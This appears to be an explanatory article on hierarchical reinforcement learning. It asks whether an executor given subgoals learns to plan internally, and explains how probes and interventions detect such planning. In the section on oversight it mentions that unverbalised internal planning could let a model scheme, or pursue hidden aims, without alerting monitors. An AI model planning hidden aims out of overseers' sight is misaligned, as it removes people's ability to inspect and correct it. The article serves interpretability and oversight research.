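# Can an AI Be Limited to Carrying Out Subgoals Without Learning to Plan Internally?

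## What would it mean to carry out subgoals without planning?

Many AI systems for long tasks split the work between two parts. A planner chooses subgoals, which are intermediate states on the way to a larger goal, and an executor chooses the actions to reach each one. In a delivery robot, the planner might issue "reach the doorway" and then "reach the lift", while the executor steers the wheels. When the parts learn by trial and error, researchers call this hierarchical reinforcement learning.

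The split determines which part of the system picks the doorway, but not how the executor gets there. A neural network that has learned to reach doorways might respond to each patch of floor in a fixed way. Or it might work out a whole route internally before its first move, in which case the system contains a second planner that nobody designed. Whether designers can prevent this depends on what counts as planning inside a network and how anyone would detect it.

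### A robot, a wall and a doorway

Suppose a robot (R) on a floor of 25 squares has to reach a doorway (D). A wall (#) fills most of the middle column, with gaps at the top and bottom.

```
.  .  .  .  .
R  .  #  .  D
.  .  #  .  .
.  .  #  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

Through the top gap the doorway is six moves away. Through the bottom gap it is ten.

The vocabulary for describing the robot's task comes from reinforcement learning, and Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, give it in standard form. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the robot's square. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, a single number: say 1 when the robot enters the doorway and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. A goal-conditioned policy takes the subgoal as a further input,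 so one network can serve for doorways and lifts alike. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected *return*, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much less later rewards count. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under the agent's policy. With γ = 0.9, the robot's starting square has a value of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 if the robot goes through the top gap and 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 if it goes through the bottom one.

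An agent can arrive at such values in two ways, which Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, lay out side by side. A model-based learner estimates what each action does to the state and what reward follows, then computes values by chaining those one-step predictions together. A model-free learner skips the predictions and corrects a stored value after every move:

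V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the square the robot has just left, s′ is the square it has entered, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose all values start at zero and α is 0.5. On the first successful trip, only the value of the last square before the doorway changes, from 0 to 0.5. On the second trip, the value of the square before that one rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Over many trips, the effect of the doorway's reward spreads backwards until every square on the route has a useful value.

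### Three executors, one set of moves

Now give the robot three different executors in turn.

The lookup table holds one action for each of the 21 open squares outside the doorway. Choosing an action in the starting square only requires reading that square's entry, which is "up".

The distance follower holds a number for each square, the count of moves left to the doorway. It compares the neighbouring squares and steps to the lowest number. (Distances and values carry the same information here, since a square d moves away is worth 0.9 to the power d − 1.)

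The searching network receives the map as input. Before each move, it traces a route through the top gap and a route through the bottom gap, compares their lengths, and takes the first step of the shorter route.

If all three executors break ties the same way, each goes up, right four times, and down. An observer could not tell which one was running, even after watching many trips across this floor.

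Only the searching network plans, at least by the definition that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) propose in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They found planning in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and older definitions were of little use to them because those presuppose an explicit model of the environment. In their account, an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The searching network meets all three conditions, and the lookup table meets none. The distance follower comes closer because it compares options, but those options are single steps. It never forms a sequence of actions, and its information about the far side of the wall was stored before the trip began.

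The distance follower is a case of *cached planning*. It behaves as well as a planner, using values or habits learned in training. Planning may have produced those values. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which an agent searches over possible futures to choose its next action, from background planning, in which it uses imaginary trajectories to improve its policy. A robot could practise navigating the floor in simulation all night and still act by table lookup in the morning. Internal planning here means only decision-time planning.

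*Lookahead* is a weaker notion than planning. An agent looks ahead if information about its later steps helps determine the present one. A network that represents "top gap" at the starting square and turns upwards because of it would be looking ahead, even if it had never considered the bottom gap. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) present evidence that a chess network uses its own future moves along one line of play. They note as a limitation that they did not test whether it compares several lines.

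A *world model* differs from planning because it is information, and planning is a process. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation, with bounded error, of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. A world model must predict what happens when the robot moves, so a record of where the walls stand is not enough. The distance follower already needs a small part of one, because it must match each action to the square that action leads to. An executor could have a perfect simulator of the building in memory and still choose every action from a lookup table, without ever running the simulator. So evidence that an executor has a world model shows only that it has one ingredient of planning.

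A network can also plan without trying routes one at a time, though the word "search" may suggest otherwise. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, describe a network in which each unit stands for a place at a future time, such as "at the top gap in three moves". Units that could belong to the same path excite one another, and units that would put the agent in two places at once inhibit one another. The connections between units encode the map. Given a start and a goal, the activity settles on an entire path, and when a short and a long path compete, it reliably settles on the short one. The network contains no list of candidate routes, but paths form, compete and determine the next step, which seems to meet all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions. A check for internal planning that looks only for step-by-step search would not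 detect this kind of planning.

### Tests that could separate them

If the top gap is closed and the robot's input shows this, the lookup table still sends the robot up, then right, then into the obstruction until the battery runs out. The distance follower does slightly better but still fails. Beside the closed gap, the robot stands on a square marked 4 and its lowest open neighbour is marked 5, so it keeps stepping away and back again. The searching network goes round through the bottom gap in ten moves on its first attempt.

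The psychologist Edward Tolman tested this principle with rats, and Russek and colleagues simulate a version on a grid. They stress that the difference between the two kinds of learner is categorical and unrelated to learning speed. A model-based agent can choose correctly without retraining, while a model-free one generally has to travel the routes affected by the change first.

An agent's ability to adapt without planning depends on what changes on the map. Russek and colleagues also examine an agent that stores, for each state, how often it expects to visit every other state later on. When the reward moves to a new square, this agent adjusts at once by combining its stored visit counts with the new reward. When a passage closes, the stored counts are wrong and the agent fails. Executors regularly receive new subgoals, and one that handles an unfamiliar doorway may be using stored predictions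 of this kind. Changing the walls is therefore a better test of planning than changing the subgoal, but it still isn't conclusive. A network trained on thousands of floor plans could have learned the rule "head for the nearest open gap", which solves the altered floor without comparing routes.

Another test is to give the executor extra time to compute before it acts. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps, which gave its recurrent network fifteen extra rounds of computation. Waiting does not change the entries in a lookup table or improve stored distances, but a process that extends routes bit by bit should get further and choose better. A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a network that fits its whole search into a single pass through its layers would repeat the same pass and gain nothing from the delay.

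Both tests are behavioural, and behaviour alone can leave it unclear whether a system has a goal or a plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model steering through grids with walls, a setting close to the delivery robot's. Many of the model's moves were wrong for the real grid. But when the researchers reconstructed its internal picture of the grid from its activations, an average of 58 per cent of those wrong moves were right for that picture. A system that navigates poorly may therefore still have a goal or a plan, and a failed detour could come from an inaccurate internal map.

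### Looking inside

The researchers used *probes* to reconstruct that picture. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some fact, such as which square holds the goal or which way the agent will turn three moves later. If the probe predicts accurately on cases it wasn't trained on, the fact can be recovered from the activations.

A probe can predict a network's later moves even if the network does no planning. On the unchanged floor, the robot's current square fixes the rest of its route, so a probe given only that square could predict every later move, and it would do so equally well for the lookup table and the searching network. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, make the same point with a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its future outputs can be decoded perfectly, though it does no planning. Careful studies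 therefore run controls. Bush and colleagues trained matching probes on the raw observation to see how much a probe could predict without the network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of the chess network with random weights, where accuracy at predicting a move two turns ahead fell from 92 per cent to 15. Arghal and colleagues varied the size of their probe, reasoning that if the probe were doing the navigation, larger ones would keep doing better, but they found that larger probes did not keep improving.

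Even when a probe beats its controls, it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives perhaps the clearest demonstration of this difference. Ma and Rui asked language models to complete rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe on the activations at the line break, before the second line begins, could predict the coming rhyme well. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet that called for a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples, but the replacement had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line and did not use the information at the line break.

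The replacement step is a *causal intervention*, and this kind is called activation patching. To test the delivery robot, researchers would run the network once with the top gap open and once with it closed, then copy a chosen piece of the second run's activations into the first. If the robot then turns down instead of up, that piece carries information about the gap, and the robot's choice depends on that information.

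A failed intervention may only mean that the researcher edited too little or in the wrong place. Arghal and colleagues could decode a rough map from a single layer of their model, but patching changed the model's choices only when they patched every layer at once. A successful intervention shows that a model uses the edited information, but not that it compares alternatives. Changing a stored distance would redirect the distance follower too. To establish planning in the full sense, a researcher also has to show that the model forms alternatives and chooses between them based on their predicted consequences.

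A network also does not always act on what it has worked out. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same chess network and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. The lookahead was operating normally and still influenced the output, but a learned preference for safe play in the late layers outweighed it. When the researchers steered the network against that preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. An executor could likewise contain a sound plan but show no sign of it in its behaviour until something weakened whatever was overriding it.

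### What "limited to subgoals" can mean

A designer might mean at least three things by an executor limited to carrying out subgoals, and a system can satisfy one without the others.

The executor may be limited by its *role*. The planner picks the doorway, and the executor receives one subgoal at a time without choosing the next. Options and feudal learning, two classic designs for hierarchical agents, both divide planner and executor in this way. This division restricts what passes between the two parts but not what either computes internally, so the searching network fully satisfies it.

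It may be limited by its *reward*. Klissarov and colleagues distinguish the reward for a subgoal from the reward the environment gives for the whole task. A robot that earns 1 for the doorway and nothing for the parcel has no direct incentive to work out what lies beyond the doorway. It does have an incentive to work out how to reach the doorway, and training can exploit the difference between 0.59 and 0.39. A designer could go further and set γ to 0, which makes the executor *myopic*, meaning that only the immediate result of an action counts. But then every square except those next to the doorway has a value of zero, so the robot gets no guidance at the starting square. Placing subgoals one step apart would fix this, but the planner would then be choosing every step.

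The limit may instead be on what its network can compute. A designer might use an actual table, withhold the map, or build a network too shallow to trace six moves. Of the three limits, only this one directly rules out internal planning. It also rules out the ten-move detour, unless the planner detects the closed gap and issues "reach the bottom gap" instead.

The distinction matters for oversight because the planner's output can take a form that people understand. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose skills have names such as "reach the stairs". A person can follow and correct its decisions at that level, but not at the level of forces on its joints. An overseer can also inspect a list of subgoals before the robot moves. But if the executor is told to "reach the doorway" and also computes what to do beyond it, the list is accurate but incomplete. Finding a plan in the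 executor's activations takes probes, controls and interventions, with all the difficulties described above. Hanna and Ameisen point out that such unverbalised planning could let a model scheme, or pursue hidden aims, without alerting external monitors.

An executor barred from internal planning could still act on long-term consequences. If training rewarded consequences that come long after the executor reaches the doorway, its stored values can reflect them, and it will follow those values without forming a plan that anyone could find. But it could not work out a new route to those consequences if the building changed.

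## How do hierarchical learning systems divide planning from execution?

An executor's designers choose what it observes, what earns it reward, and when control returns to the planner. These choices determine how much the executor's stored values reflect what happens beyond the doorway. Options, feudal learning and goal-conditioned learning are three families of design that differ in these choices.

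### Options

An option is a stretch of behaviour that a planner can choose as if it were a single action. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by three components, ⟨I, π, β⟩. The *initiation set* I contains the states in which the option may start. The policy π chooses actions while the option runs. The *termination condition* β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there. In one of the paper's examples, a robot's option for docking with its battery charger can start only when the charger is in sight, and it stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

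The planner is a policy over options. It observes the state, selects an option that can start there, and selects again when that option stops. Single actions count as options that last one step, so a planner can mix "go to the lift" with "move left". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the options framework as the most widely used formalism for actions that extend over time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses the same three components, and each option stays in control until its termination condition holds.

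To choose well, the planner has to compare behaviours of different lengths. The value of taking option o in state s, if the planner chooses as well as it can afterwards, is

Q(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)]

Here E is the expected value, k is the number of steps the option lasts, and s′ is the state where it stops. The maximum is over the options o′ that can start in s′. The first k terms are the rewards collected while the option runs, and the last is the value of the best next option, discounted by k steps instead of one.

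Suppose the delivery robot has the options "go to the top gap", "go to the bottom gap" and, from either gap, "go to the doorway". The discount factor γ is again 0.9. The top gap is three moves from the start and the doorway is three moves further, so at the gap the doorway option is worth 0.9², or 0.81. Going to the top gap is worth 0.9³ × 0.81 ≈ 0.59. The bottom gap is five moves from the start and the doorway is five moves further, so going to the bottom gap is worth 0.9⁵ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.39. Counting single moves gave the same values earlier, but the planner now makes only two decisions for the robot's six or ten moves.

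Sutton and colleagues measured this saving on a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. When they planned with single moves, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one square per round of computation. With ready-made options for reaching the hallways, every square had an accurate value after two rounds. This case was favourable because the goal was a hallway. When they put the goal in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it, so the planner also needed single moves.

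The equation includes only where an option started and stopped, how long it ran and how much reward it collected, not the moves inside it. Sutton and colleagues call an option treated this way an "indivisible, opaque unit". The planner therefore gets the same numbers from a lookup table as from a searching network if both reach the top gap in three moves.

A designer can write an option's policy by hand or let the option learn one. For learning, Sutton and colleagues attach a subgoal value g to each state where the option may stop. A hallway option gets 1 for its target hallway and 0 for any other way out of the room. It then learns the value of each action a by one of two updates:

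- while the option continues: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]
- when it stops in s′: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ g(s′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the ordinary task reward, so the option takes account of rewards it collects on the way. But the second update ends the calculation at the hallway, so rewards beyond it have no influence unless the designer builds them into g. Sutton and colleagues point out that, apart from this cut-off, the option's problem has the same mathematical form as the original task, and the same learning and planning methods apply to it.

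In the simplest options, the executor uses only the current state. In others, it also uses what has happened since the option started, which lets it time out after too many steps, but it cannot use anything earlier. The definition does not otherwise restrict what the executor observes, so the executor may see the state in more detail than the planner does.

The planner can also take back control before an option finishes. At each step, it can compare the value of continuing the option with the value of choosing again, and switch if choosing again has the higher value. Sutton and colleagues prove that interrupting options in this way does at least as well as always letting them finish. If the top gap closes and the planner's values reflect the closure, it can abandon an option that can no longer reach its target.

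### Options that learn from the task reward

Choosing good subgoals is hard, and *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) presents a method that doesn't need them. The designer specifies only the number of options. Each option starts with an untrained policy and termination rule, and training adjusts both to raise the return on the whole task.

One training step goes as follows. The current option ω takes action a in state s, and the environment returns a reward R and a new state s′. A part of the system called the critic then updates its estimate of how good a was under ω, moving it towards

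R + γ[(1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, ω) + β(s′) max Q(s′, ω′)]

The option either continues from s′, with probability 1 − β(s′), or stops, and the planner picks the best option ω′. The option's policy then shifts towards actions with high estimated values. Its termination rule shifts according to whether the estimated value of continuing from s′ is above or below the average value of the planner's choices there. If continuing is worth 0.5 and the planner's choices average 0.6, the option becomes more likely to stop in s′ next time.

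The final term in that formula covers everything that happens after the option stops. An action early in one option can therefore gain value from a parcel that the robot delivers three options later. Bacon and colleagues contrast this with giving an option its own subgoal reward, which trains it without regard to how changes in its behaviour affect the overall return. An option-critic executor still doesn't choose which option comes next, but its reward and horizon are those of the whole task.

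"The Option-Critic Architecture" tested its method in the four-rooms grid. The goal stayed in one doorway for 1,000 episodes, then moved to a random place in another room. The option-critic agent recovered faster than two agents that learned with single actions only. Its options also tended to stop near doorways, although the designers had not marked doorways as subgoals.

### Feudal learning

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton proposed a much stricter division, with a chain of command modelled on a feudal estate. Their agent searches a maze for a goal. They divide the maze into quarters and keep quartering each part until they reach single squares. Every area larger than one square has a manager, which gives one of five commands to the level below: go north, south, east or west, or search for the goal inside the present area. A manager in the middle of the chain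 therefore plans for the level below while carrying out a command from the level above.

Under *reward hiding*, a manager receives a reward for carrying out the command it was given, whether or not the command was a good one. If the command is "go east" and the agent goes east, the manager receives its reward even when the goal lies to the west. If the agent disobeys and reaches the goal by chance, the manager receives nothing. The lower levels can therefore learn to move around competently before the system first finds the goal.

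*Information hiding* limits what each manager can observe. A manager receives its own command but not the one its superior is trying to satisfy. The superior observes whether the manager succeeded and at what cost, but not which commands the manager issued. Each manager also observes the agent's position only in as much detail as its own choices require.

Control returns to a manager when the agent crosses from one of the manager's areas into another. Some commands are impossible to carry out, such as searching for the goal in an area that does not contain it, so the system also needs a time limit.

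On a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first because it wasted many moves on commands that the lower levels could not yet carry out. Later it learned much faster, and the same pattern appeared after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They made little effort to tune either system and advise caution about the comparison. The feudal system also learned to carry out commands that did not help it find the current goal, such as crossing between two quarters that the best route avoided.

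The secrecy was meant to make learning more efficient, since a manager with less information has fewer situations to learn about. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that a sub-manager with access to the higher-level command could sometimes do better by bypassing its own manager. But if every sub-manager had all that information, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze.

Reward hiding and information hiding together remove any incentive for an executor to work towards something beyond its command. The executor still has an incentive to carry out the command, which can take many moves. In the maze, each manager's stored values are path lengths to a neighbouring area. The only reason these executors do not plan internally is that each one is a table of values.

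### Feudal learning with neural networks

In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) built such a system for Atari games and 3D mazes, with a planner called the Manager and an executor called the Worker. They wanted the Manager to set explicit goals partly because, when options are learned only from the task reward, the system tends to use one option for everything or switch options at every step.

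The Manager and the Worker both receive the output of a shared network that processes the screen image. The Manager turns this output into its own compact description of the situation, a list of numbers that marks a point in a *latent state space*. The goal it gives the Worker is a direction in that space. The Manager learns the axes, so they have no names, but a direction might correspond to something like "closer to the key" or "further up". Vezhnevets and colleagues prefer directions to destinations because a Worker can more reliably shift the state in some direction than reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many places. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, for example, "swim up for air" makes sense almost anywhere under water.

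The Manager learns from the task reward alone. If the return is better than expected, training turns the goal towards the direction in which the state moved over the next c steps, with c set to 10. If the return is worse, training turns the goal away from that direction. The designers block the Worker's training signal from reaching the Manager, since otherwise the goals would become internal variables with no particular meaning.

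The Worker earns an *intrinsic reward* for following the goals:

I(t) = (1/c) × Σ cos(s(t) − s(t − i), g(t − i)), summed over i = 1, …, c

Here s(t) is the latent state at step t and g(t) is the goal. The cosine compares the direction of the state's movement with that of a goal, regardless of how far the state moved. It is 1 when the directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For example, suppose c is 2. If the state has moved exactly along the latest goal since the previous step, the first cosine is 1. If its movement over two steps is at 60 degrees to the earlier goal, the second is 0.5, and the Worker earns the average, 0.75.

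Under Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding, the Worker would learn only from the intrinsic reward. Vezhnevets and colleagues instead train it on a weighted sum, R + αI, where R is now the return from the game, I is the return from the intrinsic reward, and α is a number between 0 and 1. They also tested a purely feudal Worker, which received only the intrinsic reward. It beat the other altered versions of the system but did worse than the full one, so they gave up reward hiding.

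The change also extends the Worker's horizon. A designer can make the Worker more short-sighted than the Manager by giving it a lower discount factor. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the values were 0.999 for the Manager and 0.99 for the Worker. But even at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37 per cent of its full amount, so the Worker learns from rewards well beyond the ten steps that each goal covers.

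The Manager produces a new goal at every step, and the Worker never hands back control. The Worker receives a blend of recent goals, so its instructions change gradually. The connection between the Manager and the Worker has no constant term, which prevents the Worker from learning to ignore the goals. As a check, Vezhnevets and colleagues held one goal from a game of *Seaquest* fixed for a whole episode. Different goals kept the submarine in different parts of the screen, and one made it surface for air.

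The Worker is also a much more capable learner than a lookup table. It receives as much of the screen as the Manager does, and its recurrent memory of 256 units carries information from one step to the next, so it could in principle hold part of a plan.

### Policies that take the goal as an input

A FeUdal Worker follows directions that only its own Manager produces, whereas goal-conditioned learning uses goals that a person could write down, such as a position on the floor. The value function Q(s, a, g) takes the goal as an additional input and estimates the return from action a in state s when the goal is g. A network that learns this function can also handle goals that never came up in training. Klissarov and colleagues treat goal-conditioned learning as a special case of the options framework, with the goal as the option's label.

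The usual reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal. This is easy to specify but hard to learn from, because an agent that never reaches its goal receives −1 every time and cannot tell good attempts from bad ones. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) solve this by relabelling failed attempts as if the outcome had been the goal. They compare this to a hockey shot that misses to the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

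Suppose the delivery robot sets out for the doorway and ends up in the bottom right corner. The system stores the trip as a failure to reach the doorway. It then stores a second copy with the corner as the goal, recalculates the rewards so that the trip counts as a success, and trains on both copies. This is valid because the goal affects which moves the robot chooses but not where each move takes it.

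Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a task in which an agent must turn one string of bits into a target string, flipping one bit at a time. A standard learner could solve this for strings of up to 13 bits, and hindsight relabelling raised the limit to 50. There are about a trillion strings of 40 bits, so an agent that explores at random will practically never match a target of that length. The method also taught a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects from a signal that indicated only success or failure, and the trained policies worked on a physical arm.

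A goal-conditioned executor therefore learns about far more than its assigned subgoals, because it also treats every place it reaches by accident as a goal and learns a route to it. With a reward of −1 per step, its value estimates also measure the number of steps to a goal, though they may not be accurate for goals further away than any in training.

### An executor that changes while the planner learns

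When a planner and the goal-conditioned executor below it learn at the same time, the planner's records can become outdated. Early in training, the planner may request the top gap and a clumsy executor may drive into the wall, so the records link that request to hitting the wall. Those records are wrong once the executor becomes competent. Dayan and Hinton avoided this problem by letting a manager learn from a move only if the levels below had done what it ordered, but this wastes all the other experience. Two later systems, HIRO and HAC, rewrite the old records instead.

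*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum et al., 2018) introduced HIRO, which divides an agent into a planner and an executor. Every c steps, the planner sets a new subgoal, which is a desired change in the agent's position and posture. The executor observes the full state and the subgoal. After each move, its reward is the negative of the remaining distance to the target, and it never receives the task reward. If the subgoal is "four squares to the right" and the robot moves one square right, the system updates the subgoal to "three squares to the right" so that the target stays in place. After c steps, the planner sets the next subgoal, whether or not the executor has reached the last one.

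HIRO corrects an old record by storing the subgoal that would bring the current executor's actions closest to the recorded ones. It chooses from ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. The planner then learns as if it had issued the chosen subgoal.

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) describes Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which trains each level as if the levels below it were already perfect. HAC stacks two or three goal-conditioned policies. Each policy has at most H attempts to reach its subgoal and returns control when it succeeds, when it runs out of attempts, or when the agent reaches a goal set by a higher level. The reward at every level is −1 until that level reaches its own goal and 0 when it does.

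Suppose H is 5 and the planner sets the doorway, six moves away, as the subgoal. After five moves the robot is on the square just above the doorway. HAC changes the record to show that square as the subgoal and the robot as having reached it. A perfect executor given that subgoal would have produced the same outcome, so the record stays valid however much the real executor changes.

With this correction alone, the planner would get no experience of unreachable subgoals and might keep setting them. HAC therefore tests some subgoals by having the lower levels follow their current policies without the random variation they normally add to explore. If they miss the subgoal, the planner receives a penalty of −H. After enough tests, the planner stops setting the doorway as a subgoal from six moves away.

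The evidence on which correction works better is mixed. Levy and colleagues found that the two-level version of HAC did much better than HIRO on each of three simulated robotics tasks. They suggest that HIRO's planner may be unable to learn anything useful until the executor settles. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) reports the opposite ranking for the two styles of relabelling in a task where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. That comparison covered one maze and averaged about five runs.

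A simpler remedy is to train the executor first and then freeze it. Nachum and colleagues trained one on random subgoals for two million steps before training the planner. The frozen executor helped in a fairly uniform environment where the robot gathers apples and avoids bombs. It hurt in harder tasks, where the robot has to walk round a block and push it aside to clear its path, or push a block into a chasm and cross on top. They explain that these tasks call for different low-level behaviour at different stages, so the executor needs to keep learning as the robot gets further.

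Hiding the task reward from HIRO's executor does not stop it from adapting to the task, because it practises the subgoals the task requires. With enough training, an executor could learn regularities in the order of those subgoals, even though none of the designs here gives it the next subgoal in advance.

### What each design withholds

The table shows what the executor is denied in each design. "Later subgoals" means direct access to what the planner will request next.

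| Design | Task reward | Long horizon | Global state | Later subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options with subgoal values | Partly: it gets only rewards earned while it runs | Yes: learning stops where the option stops | No | Yes |
| Option-critic | No | No | No | Yes, but their effects enter its values |
| Feudal learning | Yes | Yes: it learns only to complete its command | Partly: each manager covers one area | Yes, and the higher-level command too |
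| FeUdal Networks | No | Partly: its discount factor can be lower | No | Yes |
| HIRO | Yes | Partly: its values assume the current subgoal never changes | No | Yes |
| HAC | Yes, below the top level | Yes: at most H attempts per subgoal | No | Yes |

The global state column matters most for internal planning, because an executor that sees the walls and gaps has the information it needs to work out a route. Only the feudal maze restricts the executor's view by design.

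Reaching a subgoal is still a multi-step problem. Levy and colleagues describe every level of HAC, including the lowest, as learning to solve a shortest-path problem. Bacon and colleagues warn that learning a policy for a subgoal can, in the worst case, take as much work as solving the entire task.

Even HIRO's reward, which looks the most short-sighted of the six because it depends only on the distance left after each move, can favour a detour. Suppose the subgoal is the doorway, four squares to the right of the robot. An executor that maximised only its next reward would move one square right and stop at the wall, three squares from the doorway. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there forever gives a total penalty of 30. Going up and through the top gap at first raises the straight-line distance from 3 to about 3.2, but the total penalty for the trip is only about 9. Training therefore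 favours an executor that moves to a worse position now to reach a better one later.

An executor can acquire that behaviour by storing good values for every square or by comparing routes before it moves. All six designs reward the two methods equally if they produce the same moves, and none forbids comparing routes. The early executors were tables and could only store values. The executors in FeUdal Networks, HIRO and HAC's robotics tasks are neural networks, and their designs don't specify which method they learn.

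## Does a short horizon remove the need for a world model?

Several of the six designs cut off the executor's horizon at the current subgoal. If an agent can reach nearby goals without predicting what its actions do, a short horizon might keep an executor from acquiring a world model, which is an ingredient of planning. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent competent at long sequences of subgoals must have a world model, and that an agent whose goals all end at the next step does not need one. A typical executor falls between these cases, since it gets one subgoal at a time but needs many moves to reach it.

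### Competence at sequences of subgoals

Theorem 1 concerns an environment with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always observes the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

Each subgoal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent must meet the subgoals of a sequence in order, and a goal may allow a choice between sequences. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

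The theorem allows for an imperfect agent, whose *failure rate* δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. If that policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72 per cent of the time. The same δ must hold for every goal up to depth n. The policy of any such agent determines a world model, whatever its architecture or training. The theorem assumes this competence, so it doesn't show whether practice on near goals would produce competence at far ones.

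### How a choice between goals reveals a probability

Suppose one square on the delivery robot's floor is slippery. Moving up from it works with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. A researcher who doesn't know this number can give the robot goals and watch its first action. The researcher offers two alternatives:

- move left first, then try the slippery move ten times and succeed at most k times
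- move right first, then try the slippery move ten times and succeed more than k times

The robot returns to the slippery square after each try. Its first move commits it to one alternative, so a competent robot should pick the likelier one. The chance of at most k successes is 35 per cent when k is 6, so the robot should go right, and 62 per cent when k is 7, so it should go left. The researcher raises k from 0 and notes where the robot switches from right to left. The switch happens when k is 7, and 7 out of 10 tries gives an estimate of 0.7. The researcher needs only the robot's first move, so the robot never has to make the ten tries.

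An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point, but only if the alternatives are close in probability. With δ = 0.1, it can choose the less likely alternative only when that alternative is at least 90 per cent as likely as the other. The alternatives are never that close in the example, so the robot still switches at 7. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. More tries narrow the range. The researcher recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

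### How accurate the model must be

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, Theorem 1 guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each try uses two subgoals: get to the slippery square and make the move, then land where the goal requires. The opening move is one more, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the bound works out as follows:

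| Subgoals (n) | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

An estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by at most 0.5. At a depth of 2, the theorem's bound is above that, so it doesn't limit the error for this transition. At a depth of 501, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must encode the probability to within 0.1.

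The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a gap is blocked one time in a hundred, an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 51 could be off by about 0.02, twice the true probability. It might act as if the gap were always open.

The depth n counts subgoals, not time steps. "Reach the doorway eventually" has a depth of 1 whether the doorway is six moves away or six thousand. An executor that receives one subgoal at a time can therefore have the shortest possible horizon in subgoals even when each subgoal takes thousands of moves.

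Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. After 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 for goals up to depth 10, 0.034 up to depth 50 and 0.031 up to depth 200, after which it stopped improving. After only 500 steps, the error never fell below 0.155, presumably because deeper goals cannot reveal knowledge that an agent lacks. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the average error still fell with depth at about the predicted rate.

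However, these agents were model-based. Each built a model from its experience and planned with it. The experiment confirms that a researcher can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it does not test whether a model-free network would acquire one.

### Goals that end at the next step

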